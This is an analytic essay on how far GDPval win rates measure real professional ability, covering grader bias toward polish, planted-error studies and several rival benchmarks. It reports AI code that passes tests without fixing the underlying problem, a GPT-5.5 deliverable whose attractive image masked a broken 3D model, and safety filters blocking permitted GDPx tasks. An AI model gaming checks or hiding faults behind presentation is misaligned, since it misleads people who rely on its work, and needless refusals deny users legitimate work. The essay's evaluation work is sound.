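People who complain that graders "reward polish" can mean that presentation affects verdicts, that it affects them more than it should, or that it can make a wrong deliverable beat a right one. Each claim needs different evidence. An employer would expect presentation to count for something, because clients care about it too. A win rate is misleading only if graders care more about presentation than the people who will use the document do, and it is most misleading if graders accept serious errors because the layout is attractive.

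### Clues in GDPval's own results

In the first results, Claude Opus 4.1, whose strength was layout, ranked above GPT-5, which Patwardhan and colleagues found more accurate at following instructions and at calculation. Graders who cared only about accuracy would presumably have put GPT-5 first, so presentation probably affected the ranking. But the two models had different tools. The researchers ran Claude through its own app to give it a new feature for creating and analysing files, while GPT-5 had web search and a tool for running code. A better file tool can improve a spreadsheet's formulas as well as its appearance.

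The models' results also varied with the type of file they had to produce. The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025) gives these rates from a chart in the GDPval paper:

| Type of deliverable | Claude Opus 4.1 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 14% | 22% |
| Excel spreadsheet | 45% | 36% |
| Other formats | 50% | 49% |

Claude also scored 46% on PDFs and 48% on PowerPoint files. Most of its rates are close to its overall win-or-tie rate of 47.6%, so they probably include ties.

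OpenAI doesn't explain why the models did so badly on plain text. The Decoder suggests that layout sways graders, and that models lose this advantage when there is nothing to lay out. GPT-5's results don't fit that explanation well. It also did worst on plain text, even though its formatting was often badly flawed and so gave it little advantage on other tasks. The tasks themselves may be the reason. Patwardhan and colleagues caution that plain-text tasks tend to come from different occupations and involve different kinds of work. If those tasks are harder for models, or if professionals are especially good at them, the models would score lower even if graders ignored layout.

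Comparing the two models on the same type of file avoids this problem, because both did the same tasks. GPT-5 leads Claude by 8 points on plain text and trails it by 9 on spreadsheets, as we would expect if Claude gained from how its files look. But more than 80% of the deliverables are PDFs, spreadsheets or "other" files, so the plain-text rates come from a few dozen tasks at most, and an 8-point gap on so few tasks could be chance.

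An experiment with a single model gives clearer evidence. Patwardhan and colleagues gave GPT-5 a long extra prompt, most of it about appearance. It told the model to avoid unusual characters and fonts, make charts large enough to read, turn every page into an image, and check for cut-off or overlapping text. GPT-5 then inspected its own pages in 97% of runs, up from 15%, and its win rate against professionals rose by 5 percentage points, nearly as much as its largest gain from extra reasoning effort.

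The prompt also instructed the model to match each part of the request to the part of the deliverable that answered it, and to open every file to make sure it worked. Some of the 5 points may come from these checks rather than from cosmetic repairs. Those repairs fixed real faults, too. An accountant can't send a client a report covered in black squares, so a grader is right to mark it down. The experiment is good evidence that visible defects lower a model's win rate, but it doesn't show whether extra polish on an already clean document would raise it.

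The graders' written justifications suggest that they looked well beyond appearance. Patwardhan and colleagues sorted the justifications for four models by main reason. Claude, Gemini and Grok lost most often because they had not fully followed the instructions. Gemini and Grok often failed to supply promised files, did not use the reference data, or used the wrong format. A grader who judged only by appearance would not have noticed the unused data. Only GPT-5, which had the fewest problems with instructions, lost mainly because of formatting.

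But the justifications can't rule out a bias toward presentation. Each one got a single label, which hides any secondary reasons, and "following instructions" includes some presentation, since a request may specify a file format or house style. Graders also don't always know what influenced them. Above all, they can't mention errors they missed, so their justifications don't help find wrong deliverables that won because they looked right.

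### Planted errors and confident prose

To measure how often people miss errors, researchers need to know where the errors are, so Wu and Aji (2023) planted them in *Style Over Substance*. They had GPT-4 answer 40 general-knowledge questions in several ways: correctly, with minor or major factual errors, and with correct facts but the spelling or grammar mistakes of someone learning English. Each kind of answer had one version of about 100 words and another of about 50. One answer with major errors recommended drinking ten cups of coffee a day for stress.

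Wu and Aji had 377 crowd workers, 20 people with at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country, and GPT-4 compare the answers in pairs. They call the 20 graduates experts, but did not require them to specialize in the subject. The graduates judged 200 pairs and spent about two minutes on each. Wu and Aji turned the verdicts into Elo ratings, and the usual chess formula converts these into the more accurate answer's expected score in a direct comparison.

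| More accurate answer | Less accurate answer | Crowd workers | Graduates | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, long | Major errors, long | 59% | 83% | 97% |
| Correct but ungrammatical, long | Major errors in good English, long | 49% | 78% | 37% |
| Correct, short | Major errors, long | 42% | 69% | 79% |
| Correct, short | Several minor errors, long | 41% | 51% | 35% |

A score below 50% means that the less accurate answer would usually win. For crowd workers, 50 extra words were enough to put an answer full of major errors ahead of a correct one. The graduates were much better at favoring accuracy. They strongly preferred bad grammar with the right facts to good English with the wrong ones, and were close to evenly split only when the longer answer had minor errors. Good grammar doesn't make an answer more accurate, but a longer answer can contain more useful detail, so length isn't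 purely a matter of presentation.

Wu and Aji knew which answers were wrong, so their experiment can separate bias from quality, which GDPval's results can't. The graduates' figures are rough because some versions appeared in only 28 of their comparisons. It is also unclear how the results would carry over to GDPval. GDPval's graders know their field and spend nearly two hours on a question, which should help them, but an omitted cost in a set of accounts is much harder to spot than advice to drink ten cups of coffee.

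In a second round, Wu and Aji asked separate questions about accuracy, helpfulness and language. Crowd workers still rated the accuracy of short correct answers and short answers with major errors almost the same, at 963 and 955 points. GPT-4 had rated answers with major errors above correct but ungrammatical ones overall. On accuracy alone it reversed that order, giving the ungrammatical answers 1,018 points and those with major errors 794. It could evidently detect many of the errors but had given them too little weight in its overall rating. A separate question about accuracy would therefore be an easy improvement to any pairwise test, at least one with competent graders.

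In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) studied tone by using hidden instructions to make several language models write either cautiously or very confidently. Crowd workers, who were told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, then marked whether each output contained a factual error. The researchers carefully checked a sample of 300 outputs themselves to estimate how many actually contained errors.

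| Tone | Crowd workers found an error | Researchers found an error |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction about tone | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Very assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The assertive outputs were about twice as likely as the cautious ones to contain an error, but crowd workers reported errors in them less than a third as often. Cautious outputs tended to be shorter and make fewer claims that could be wrong, which explains why they had fewer errors but not why people missed so many more in the assertive ones. The researchers knew what they were testing, so their own checks may have been imperfect, but that is unlikely to explain a gap as wide as the one between 2.2% and 24.6%.

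In another part of the study, Hosking and colleagues had one group of crowd workers rate the overall quality of outputs and a different group look for errors. Refusals to answer lowered the quality rating most, while factual errors lowered it much less. When people looked for specific errors before giving an overall rating, those errors affected the rating more. GDPval's graders have to justify their verdicts in writing, which may also make them more careful. Giving them a list of errors to check before they choose a winner might help more.

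These experiments show that length and a confident tone can lead people to prefer or accept false answers. But the raters, like most of those in Wen and colleagues' experiments, were not specialists and worked quickly. Given the large gap between crowd workers and graduates, GDPval's professionals may not be as easily misled.

### Votes in public arenas

Far more human verdicts are available from arenas, websites where visitors type a request, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the one they prefer. In 2024, researchers at LMArena, one of these sites, introduced a way to adjust its ranking for style. In simplified form, the method estimates the chance that model A beats model B as

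P(A wins) = σ(βA − βB + Σ γf × Δf)

Here βA and βB are the strengths of the two models. Δf is the difference between the two answers in some feature f, such as length or the number of headings, and γf is how strongly that feature is associated with winning. σ turns the total into a probability. Adding the last term to the ordinary ranking formula gives a model less credit for wins that its formatting would predict.

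*What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) applied this method to 137,293 votes, excluding ties, on French-language conversations in Compar:IA, an arena run by the French government. It also added measures of vocabulary and sentence structure. Bold text was the formatting feature most strongly linked to winning. An answer with one standard deviation more bold text than its rival had 19% higher odds of winning, after adjustment for other formatting and for which models wrote the answers. Adjusting for length and language as well reduced this to 11%. In an otherwise even contest, 11% higher odds mean winning 52.6% of the time instead of 50%.

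A small advantage in each vote can still change a ranking substantially when many models have similar ratings. Adjusting for formatting moved one version of Mistral Large from 3rd place to 24th, and the full adjustment moved 36 of 116 models by at least ten places. Yet the formatting adjustment changed which model the ratings favoured in only 5.3% of the contests, so readers who look only at the rankings could easily overestimate how much formatting matters.

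None of this shows whether voters are biased. Good models may use headings and bold text because clear structure improves an answer, in which case the adjustment would remove some of the quality it is supposed to reveal. Zilinskas and colleagues compared the rankings with seven ability tests that don't depend on votes. If formatting merely misled voters, adjusting for it should have brought the arena ranking closer to these tests. Instead, agreement was slightly lower on all seven after the adjustment, although every difference was small enough to be chance. LMArena's earlier analysis couldn't separate bias from quality either.

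Bold text was associated with 15.8% higher odds of winning when visitors voted after a single exchange, but only 3.1% higher odds after two or more. People may rely less on visual cues once they have more evidence about a model, in which case GDPval's graders should be less swayed by them than a typical arena voter. But visitors choose whether to continue a conversation, and those who do may differ from those who don't. Zilinskas and colleagues conclude that only an experiment that changes the presentation and keeps the content fixed could reveal the cause.

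### Consultants with persuasive wrong answers

An experiment at Boston Consulting Group (BCG), a management consultancy, comes closer to testing professional deliverables than studies of chat answers do. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026) studied 758 BCG consultants, about 7% of those in comparable roles. The experiment used GPT-4 in 2023. That model is now long out of date, but the experiment is still useful for understanding how people judge wrong work.

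The consultants first did a practice task without AI. The researchers then randomly assigned them to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and some training in writing prompts. Good performance could help a consultant's bonus, and those in the bottom 5% lost recognition that counted towards it.

About half of the consultants had to develop a new shoe for a neglected market. The assignment had 18 parts, including coming up with ideas, dividing customers into groups and drafting a press release. Earlier trials had shown that GPT-4 was good at this kind of work. Three people graded each response.

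The other half had to advise a chief executive on which of a company's brands had the most potential for growth. The researchers designed this task so that GPT-4 would mislead anyone who relied on it. The consultants received a spreadsheet that seemed to contain everything they needed, but notes from interviews with company insiders included details that changed the answer. GPT-4 tended to recommend the wrong brand even when given both files.

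| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 with training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoe task: quality, out of 10 | 4.38 | 5.68 | 5.86 |
| Shoe task: parts completed | 82% | 91% | 93% |
| Brand task: correct recommendation | 84% | 71% | 60% |
| Brand task: coherence, out of 10 | 5.86 | 6.90 | 7.33 |

On the shoe task, consultants with GPT-4 did more and better work and reached the last part 22% to 28% sooner. Consultants who had done poorly on the practice task improved most. Fewer spelling and grammar errors didn't explain the higher grades, since the results barely changed when the researchers adjusted for them.

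Specialists saw a smaller improvement. Five product and industrial design students with footwear experience rated the creativity of the shoe ideas and were told to ignore spelling and grammar. They scored the AI groups 12% and 14% higher than the group without AI, compared with 30% and 34% in the main analysis. Specialists may be harder to impress, but they also judged only the creativity of ideas from one part of the assignment, while the main analysis covered the quality of all 18 parts.

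On the brand task, GPT-4 made the consultants faster and less accurate. Those who had received training were wrong most often, perhaps because the training encouraged them to trust the model, though the difference between them and the untrained GPT-4 group could be chance. Dell'Acqua and colleagues then had BCG consultants from outside the experiment and business school students rate how clear, persuasive and coherent each recommendation was. They did not tell these graders which brand was correct.

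Recommendations from consultants without AI scored 5.3 on average when they were wrong and 6.0 when they were right. Wrong recommendations from consultants with AI scored 1.4 to 1.8 points higher than wrong ones from consultants without it, after adjustment for differences between the consultants. That puts them at about 7, above even the correct recommendations made without AI. A chief executive who chose between such recommendations by how well they read would often have picked the wrong brand.

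Part of the difference may come from who gave the wrong answers. Only about 20 consultants without AI got the brand task wrong, and they may have been weaker than average. About 85 consultants with AI got it wrong. Many of them would probably have been right on their own, so they may have written better recommendations partly because they were better consultants. The researchers randomly assigned people to work with or without AI, so this problem doesn't affect the overall coherence scores, which were also clearly higher with AI.

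The experiment does not show that a wrong deliverable would win a blinded comparison. The graders scored only the quality of the argument and were not asked which recommendation was correct or which they would follow. A GDPval grader would also have had the spreadsheet and the interview notes. Consultants without AI took about 38 minutes to complete the brand task, and 84% got it right, so a grader with GDPval's average of 109 minutes could have solved it independently and caught the error. A grader with the same 109 minutes could not redo a task that takes a professional seven hours, and would have to accept more of the argument without checking it.

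### When experts are stricter than a test

Clear presentation is often part of doing a job well. The golf club needs a booking procedure that a new colleague can follow, and a version with headings and well-placed screenshots would be more useful than a page of unbroken text containing the same facts. A grader who prefers the clearer version is judging its usefulness correctly. Presentation counts for too much only when it leads a grader to choose one deliverable where someone who had to use the work, and knew about its faults, would choose the other.

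Experts can also be harder to satisfy than a mechanical check. The best evidence for this comes from software. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark, gives AI systems real problems from open-source projects and runs automated tests on their solutions. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, studied how AI-written code fared when reviewed by maintainers, the developers who decide which changes go into a project. *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) reports that maintainers would not accept many of the solutions that passed the tests.

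The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* reports that four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 AI contributions. METR found that the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the contributions that passed the tests, even after it adjusted for inconsistency in their decisions. LeadDev's *AI-generated code passes far more automated tests than human* puts the figure at about half to two thirds, depending on the model.

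The Decoder reports that many of the maintainers' rejections were for functional errors, where the code passed the tests but didn't fix the underlying problem. In those cases, the reviewers found faults that the automated check had missed. The reasons matter more here than the number, because if the maintainers had mostly objected to untidy code, the result would be another example of experts caring about style.

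The maintainers had advantages that GDPval's graders lack. They knew their projects intimately, and in normal work they would have to deal with any bad code they accepted. They also decided whether each contribution was good enough to accept, whereas a GDPval grader only judges which of two deliverables is better. Unlike human developers, the AI systems, from mid-2024 to late 2025, had no chance to revise their code after feedback. METR therefore doesn't treat the rejections as evidence of a fundamental limit on what the systems could do.

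Mechanical checks can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* points out that developers often write tests to check one particular change, so the tests can fail a different solution that works just as well. Replacing expert judgement with automatic tests would reduce the influence of presentation but introduce other errors.

### An experiment that would settle the question

Evidence is missing on professionals who judge full-length deliverables and have time to check them. An experiment could supply it by varying formatting and planted errors independently. Researchers would start with AI deliverables that specialists had checked in detail and corrected. They would make four versions of each, with good or plain formatting and with or without a planted error. Graders would compare one version with the usual human deliverable, without knowing that some contained planted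 errors. No grader would see the same task twice.

The results might look like this, with invented numbers and each tie counted as half a win:

| AI deliverable | Correct | With a planted error | Cost of the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good formatting | 70% | 60% | 10 points |
| Plain formatting | 55% | 35% | 20 points |
| Gain from formatting | 15 points | 25 points | |

On average, good formatting raises the win rate by 20 points and an error lowers it by 15. Formatting also halves the effect of an error, possibly because a professional appearance makes graders less suspicious. A well-formatted deliverable with an error does better against the human's work than a plain correct one. The researchers could also have graders compare those two versions with each other, to test directly whether they prefer the incorrect one.

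Even these results wouldn't show that graders gave formatting too much weight, because a small error may matter less than a confusing layout. To settle this, the researchers could tell a second group of graders exactly what the error was and ask which deliverable they would rather use. If the second group still chose the well-formatted version with the error 60% of the time, the original graders had judged it fairly. If the second group chose it only 20% of the time, the other 40 percentage points came from original graders who had missed the error or underestimated it.

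The planted errors should vary in severity and in how hard they are to find. A wrong total is visible on the page, but graders could find the music tour's missing hotel bill only by checking the source files. Formatting may have little effect on how often graders find the first kind of error and a large effect on how often they find the second. Researchers should also plant matching errors in some of the human deliverables to test whether graders miss more errors in AI work than in human work.

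Two studies have already used parts of this design. Wu and Aji planted errors in short answers. *Style Wins, Substance Loses* (2026) presents a test for automated graders that rewrites the same scientific idea in different styles, so any change in score is a response to style. The test revealed such biases. The paper also presents an add-on that identifies stylistic features and instructs the grader to ignore them. Neither study had professionals check the kind of work in GDPval.

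A company that already runs GDPval could manage the main experiment. With 220 tasks, four versions of each and two graders per version, it would need 1,760 comparisons, fewer than the 1,980 that OpenAI collected for each model in its main results. At 109 minutes each, they would take about 3,200 hours. If the comparisons were independent, the experiment would have an 80% chance of detecting an average effect of about 7 points from either formatting or errors. It would have the same chance of detecting that formatting hides errors only if the effect of an error differed by about 13 points between the plain and well-formatted versions. The experiment could easily miss the 10-point difference in the invented table, and detecting it reliably would take about four graders per version.

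## Which tasks are tested and which are left out

A win rate describes only the kind of work in the test. OpenAI chose GDPval's tasks by narrowing the US economy to large sectors, then to occupations done mostly on a computer, and finally to assignments that someone can complete from a written request and attached files.

### From the US economy to 220 tasks

Patwardhan and colleagues began with the nine sectors that each contributed more than 5% of US GDP in the second quarter of 2024. They assigned every occupation to the sector that employs the most people in that occupation, then ranked the occupations in each sector by total wages. Total wages depend on the number of workers as well as their pay, so the list can include order clerks as well as lawyers.

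An occupation also had to be mostly digital. The researchers looked up its tasks in O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations, and had GPT-4o classify each task as digital or not. They gave more weight to tasks that O*NET rates as frequent, important and relevant to the job, and accepted the occupation if digital tasks made up at least 60% of the weighted total. They chose 44 occupations, about five per sector, whose workers together earn about $3 trillion a year.

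The 60% threshold includes jobs with a lot of physical work. Registered nurses are on the list, but GDPval tests only what they produce at a computer, such as a care plan, not their bedside care.

GDPval also excludes computer work that requires proprietary software, personal data, conversation with other people, or extensive tacit knowledge, the know-how that people pick up on the job and rarely write down. The golf-club concierge's booking procedure qualifies because everything needed for it is in two Word files, but calming a member whose house is double-booked doesn't, because it requires talking to the member.

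GDP and wages determine which occupations are in GDPval, but they don't affect how much each one counts. Every occupation has five tasks in the gold subset, so concierges influence the published rate as much as nurses or software developers. Five tasks are far too few to judge a single occupation, because one more win or loss moves its rate by 20 points. Results for whole sectors are somewhat steadier. In 2025 the strongest models came close to parity with experts in government, retail and wholesale trade, while every model did badly in some other sectors.

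Some tasks have become easier since they were written. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, estimate that about 5% of GDPval's public tasks assume a date that has since passed. One is to analyze the energy market in the first half of 2025, and a model that can search the web can now look up what happened.

### How much of a job the tasks cover

The gold subset covers 208 of the 1,470 occupational tasks that Patwardhan and colleagues counted in O*NET, or 14%. Coverage is higher for broader categories, with 25 of 35 skills and 26 of 41 types of work activity included. None of these figures measures the share of working time covered, because one task might take most of a worker's week and another an hour a year.

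The graders rated 89% of the prompts as well specified, meaning about as clear and detailed as they would expect in real work. They considered 8% underspecified and 3% overspecified. Professionals also rated how representative the tasks were of their occupation, giving an average of 4.5 out of 5. The tasks are therefore probably typical of the written assignments people in these jobs receive. The ratings don't show how much of each job consists of such assignments. The researchers also point out that in real life it often takes effort to work out what needs doing.

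Suppose that 30% of someone's job consists of self-contained deliverables like GDPval's, and that AI wins or ties on 85% of them.

| Part of the job | Share of the whole job |
|---|---|
| Self-contained deliverables, AI wins or ties | 25.5% |
| Self-contained deliverables, AI loses | 4.5% |
| Everything else, untested | 70% |

The test covers 30% of this job, and AI did as well as the professional on 85% of that part, which is 25.5% of the job. Nobody has tested the other 70%, so the share that AI could do as well as the professional might be anywhere from 25.5% to 95.5%, and no improvement in GDPval's grading would narrow that range. Saying that AI can do 85% of the job claims more than three times what the test supports, and saying that AI fails at the untested part would be just as wrong.

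The 30% is invented, but *APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of the real proportion in three well-paid jobs. It surveyed 227 financial analysts, management consultants and lawyers about how they spend their time. Core activities took up 47%, and the rest went on meetings, communication, administration, learning and unproductive time. If all the core work produced self-contained deliverables, an 85% rate would cover 40% of the job. That is probably too high, since a lawyer's core work can include negotiation, although some administrative work also produces a document.

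### Longer tasks and shorter prompts

The worked example assumes that AI does equally well on long and short deliverables. Patwardhan and colleagues found that win rates were highest on tasks that take a professional up to two hours and fell steadily as tasks got longer. The published rate doesn't show this because a half-hour task counts as much as a 100-hour one.

The share of deliverables on which AI wins or ties could be very different from the share of working hours they take. A worker might have eight deliverables that take one hour each and two that take 16 hours each. If AI matches the worker on the eight short ones and loses on both long ones, its win-or-tie rate is 80%, but the short ones take only eight of the worker's 40 hours.

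Models have since improved on longer work. Fewer than a quarter of the gold-subset tasks take under two hours, so GPT-5.5 must have done well on many longer ones to reach 84.9%. Its rate may still fall as tasks get longer, but from a higher starting point.

Patwardhan and colleagues also tested GPT-5 with less detailed prompts. They cut the prompts to 42% of their original length on average by removing details such as where to find data in the reference files, how to approach the problem and how to format the result. When human graders compared GPT-5's deliverables with the professionals', GPT-5 did worse than it had with the full prompts. It had particular trouble working out the missing context.

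The results with shortened prompts suggest that GDPval's detailed prompts give the model context it would otherwise have to work out. They don't show that professionals would cope better with the short versions. The human deliverables came from the people who wrote the tasks and knew exactly what they wanted, so shortening the prompts made the comparison harder only for GPT-5. A fairer test would also give the short prompt to a professional who didn't write the task. In an office, that person could also ask questions, which neither version of the test allows.

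### Five tests with different tasks or pass marks

Several organisations have built tests that include work GDPval leaves out, and most report much lower scores. The Remote Labor Index uses freelance projects. APEX-Agents hides the information for each task among a simulated company's files, and Agents' Last Exam often requires specialist software. DAYJOB: Tax consists of tax assignments, and GDPx covers fields such as chip design and cybersecurity.

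| Test | What counts as success | Best score | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | Graders prefer the AI's work or call a tie | 84.9% | April 2026 |
| Remote Labor Index | As good as the human's, and a client would accept it | 15.8% | Mid-2026 |
| APEX-Agents | Meets every criterion | 75.5% (revised version) | September 2026 |
| Agents' Last Exam | Full marks | 24.0% | June 2026 |
| DAYJOB: Tax | Meets at least 95% of criteria | 10.8% | October 2026 |
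| GDPx | Varies; all or nothing in finance and law | 19.3% | November 2026 |

A score below 84.9% can mean that the tasks are harder for AI or that the pass mark is stricter. Harder tasks reveal work on which AI falls short, while a stricter pass mark may lower the score of work that graders would have preferred to a professional's.

### Freelance projects with almost the same pass mark

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) is the easiest of the five to compare with GDPval. It contains 240 projects, most of them from freelancers who sold the researchers samples of past work. The projects include redesigning an engagement ring as a 3D model, drawing floor plans from a scan, and animating an advertisement to a recorded voice-over. The average project cost $633 and took the freelancer 28.9 hours, though half took 11.5 hours or less.

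Graders for the *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* compare the AI deliverable with the freelancer's. The AI deliverable passes if it satisfies the client's brief at least as well and a reasonable client would accept it. The pass rate is therefore a win-or-tie rate with an extra condition, so the standard is only slightly stricter than GDPval's. OpenAI's models nevertheless score far lower on RLI than on GDPval, according to Scale AI's RLI leaderboard.

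| Model | GDPval win-or-tie rate | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 38.8% | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 70.9% | 2.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 84.9% | 6.3% |

The GDPval rate rose by 46 points, while the Remote Labor Index rose by less than five. The models' settings differed between the two tests, but not enough to matter here.

Some of the gap could come from the grading. Unlike GDPval's graders, these graders know which deliverable is the human's, because they use it as the reference. They also spend an average of 11 minutes on a project, compared with 109 in GDPval. Their 94.4% agreement is weak evidence that they grade reliably, because so few projects pass that chance alone would give about 95%. But bias can't explain many of the failures. Of the AI deliverables that Mazeika and colleagues analysed in 2025, 36% were incomplete and 18% had corrupt or unusable files.

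Nearly all of the gap therefore comes from the tasks, particularly the kind of work involved. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that models' success rates were no lower on projects that had taken people longer, and if anything were slightly higher. Models can finish in minutes some coding and digital art that would take a person hours, but they fail to transcribe music, which a skilled musician can do quickly. GDPval's tasks are mostly research and writing, where the time a person needs may be a better guide to how hard a task is for a model.

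The best score rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to 15.8% by mid-2026, with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Part of the rise comes from giving the models more time and better tools. Brand and Burnham report that the first models had one hour per project and little relevant software, while later ones had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications, and a second AI agent that criticised drafts until they improved or the budget ran out.

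One of GPT-5.5's projects shows why checking such work takes effort. The client wanted realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom based on a 3D model. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture from an image generator and a crude, misshapen 3D model that didn't match the picture. A grader had to open the 3D file to discover this. An automated grader tried by the Center for AI Safety passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, almost three times as many as the human graders did.

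The Remote Labor Index (Mazeika et al.) excludes physical work, teamwork, projects that involve talking to the client, and work that graders couldn't inspect in a web viewer, such as back-end software. The remaining projects are heavily weighted towards design, video, audio and 3D modelling. A low score therefore gives an architect reason to doubt that AI can take over drawings, but it is little evidence about accounting work.

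### When every requirement must be met

APEX-Agents comes from Mercor, a company that supplies AI developers with professionals' expertise. Vidgen and colleagues had teams of bankers, consultants and lawyers act out client projects for five to ten days, with one person playing the client. The projects produced 33 simulated workplaces with an average of 166 files each, including emails, chats, spreadsheets and slides. The professionals then wrote 480 tasks. Brand and Burnham describe one in which the AI has to decide whether a data breach exposed personal data under EU law. The relevant documents are mixed in with files on another client and on other countries' privacy laws.

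The tasks are shorter than GDPval's. Their writers estimated that they would take 1.8 hours on average, and other experts who did a fifth of them needed about 1.4 hours. Having to find the right files makes the tasks harder for AI, and Mercor's contributors also made them harder by testing drafts on leading models and revising them in response. Brand and Burnham think it is unclear how much this process made the tasks unlike ordinary work.

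Each task has about four criteria, and an attempt passes only if it meets them all. In January 2026 the best model, Gemini 3 Flash, passed 24.0% of the time but met 39.5% of the criteria on average. *The AI Productivity Index* (Bencheck, Vidgen and colleagues, 2025), an earlier Mercor test, gave models similar professional questions but supplied the necessary documents with the request. Both tests include GPT-5, so its results can be used to separate the effect of the tasks from that of the pass mark.

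| Test and scoring | GPT-5's score |
|---|---|
| Documents supplied, average share of criteria met | 67.0% |
| APEX-Agents, average share of criteria met | 32.9% |
| APEX-Agents, share of attempts that met every criterion | 18.3% |

GPT-5's score fell about 34 points because of the change of tasks and another 15 because of the strict pass mark. This split is rough, because the earlier test had about 15 criteria per question and some of them may have been easy. It also doesn't apply directly to GDPval, because a deliverable could fail APEX-Agents and still tie with a professional's work.

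Models soon improved, and by late September Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* page listed Claude Sonnet 5.5 at 75.5% and Claude Opus 5.5 at 73.5%. Mercor had revised the dataset, so these scores aren't strictly comparable with January's 24.0%, but they suggest that neither cluttered files nor an all-or-nothing pass mark is a lasting obstacle in this kind of work.

Progress on *Agents' Last Exam* may be slower because its tasks are more varied. To build it, Sun, Han and colleagues (2026) asked professionals in 55 fields of computer-based work for projects that had taken them days or weeks. More than a third of the public tasks rely mainly on software with a graphical interface, such as 3D design programs. Computer checks do most of the scoring.

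GPT-5.5, running in OpenAI's coding agent Codex, had the best overall result. Sun and colleagues report both the share of tasks that received full marks and the average score, which gives partial credit.

| Group of tasks | Full marks | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Near-Term, 67 tasks | 38.1% | 64.7% |
| Full-Spectrum, 55 tasks from all 55 fields | 22.7% | 36.0% |
| Last-Exam, 38 tasks | 0.0% | 11.2% |

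Overall, GPT-5.5 got full marks on 24.0% of tasks, 61 points below its win-or-tie rate on GDPval. Its average score, weighted by the number of tasks in each group, is about 42%. Partial credit would therefore close about 18 points of the gap, and most of the other 43 probably come from harder tasks. An average score isn't a win rate, though, and on many tasks a deliverable that fails a basic condition still gets zero, no matter how good the rest is.

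The zero in the last row is less informative than it looks because Sun and colleagues put the hardest tasks in that group. The Full-Spectrum group is a better guide to professional work in general. The failures of a different model, Claude Opus 4.7, also suggest that the difficulty comes from the work itself. Sun and colleagues classified these failures and found that about three quarters came from misunderstanding the task or choosing the wrong approach, which they attribute mainly to missing specialist knowledge. Models often wrote a quick script instead of using the software a professional would use.

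Sun and colleagues also calculate that GDPval covers only 16 of their 55 fields. Their own test covers all 55, but they drew up the list, so any other test was likely to cover fewer of them. Each field also has equal weight in this count, whether it employs thousands of people or millions.

### A deadline nobody asked about

A client named Anna moved out of her condo in August 2024 and plans to sell it. She asks whether closing in October 2026 or January 2027 would be better for her taxes. US homeowners can exclude up to $250,000 of profit from tax if they have lived in the property for at least two of the five years before the sale, and Anna qualifies on either date. But she stops qualifying around the end of August 2027, so a long delay could be expensive.

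The case comes from Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026), a test with 50 tax assignments. GPT-6 Astra evaluated the two dates correctly but never mentioned the deadline in five attempts, while Claude Opus mentioned it every time. Anna didn't ask about the deadline and will meet it if she keeps to her plan, but a good adviser would still warn her because property sales often fall through.

In a comparison like GDPval's, leaving out a deadline would not put the AI at a disadvantage if the professional had forgotten it too. Surge AI's experts include such issues in the rubric.

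Other assignments also contain problems the client hasn't noticed. In one, a company that services silos believes it operates only in Alabama, but its dispatch log shows crews working in five states, so it may owe tax in all of them. The AI has to find such problems in a folder that typically holds about 30 files and sometimes more than 100.

An attempt passes only if it meets at least 95% of the criteria, and the best model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, managed this 10.8% of the time. Such a strict threshold can lower a score considerably. If a task has 20 criteria and a model has a 90% chance of meeting each one, independently of the others, it will meet 90% of them on average but reach the necessary 19 in only 39% of attempts. The pass rate doesn't show how near the failed attempts came, so the 10.8% doesn't mean that the model gets nine tenths of its tax work wrong. It is also impossible to say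 how much of the gap from GDPval comes from the threshold and how much from the messy records and unasked questions, though both effects are probably large.

### Whether GDP is the right guide

GDPx rejects GDPval's basis for choosing occupations. The research firm SemiAnalysis built it with 14 specialised data companies. It has 206 tasks in 11 fields, including chip design, biology, finance, law, software engineering and AI research itself, and deliberately omits government, real estate and insurance.

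Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) argue in *GDPx* that choosing tasks by share of GDP or from O*NET is "a mistake". They expect the first trillion dollars of AI revenue to come from a few fields where a slightly better model is worth a lot of money, rather than from the economy as a whole. In many ordinary jobs, the most capable models already cost more than the improvement is worth. A test that gives those jobs equal weight is therefore a poor measure of progress at the frontier.

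This is a good argument about how to compare the newest models, which GDPval now does poorly, but a much weaker one about work in general. Someone who wants to know how AI might affect clerks, nurses and estate agents needs a test that includes them, whether or not those occupations will bring in much revenue for AI companies. GDPval's equal weighting of occupations is a flaw for that purpose too, but the remedy would be to weight them by employment or wages.

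GDPx's scores are low largely because its makers wanted tasks that leading models would usually fail. At launch in early November 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 led SemiAnalysis' *GDPx* leaderboard with 12.0%. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) reports that within the month GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 19.3% and Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 16.4%.

The pass mark also affects scores. In finance and law, an attempt normally gets full credit or none, and almost every model scored zero at launch. Some models also lose points in cybersecurity, biology and alignment because their safety filters block the task. A refusal is a limitation for customers in those fields, but it isn't evidence that the model lacks the ability.

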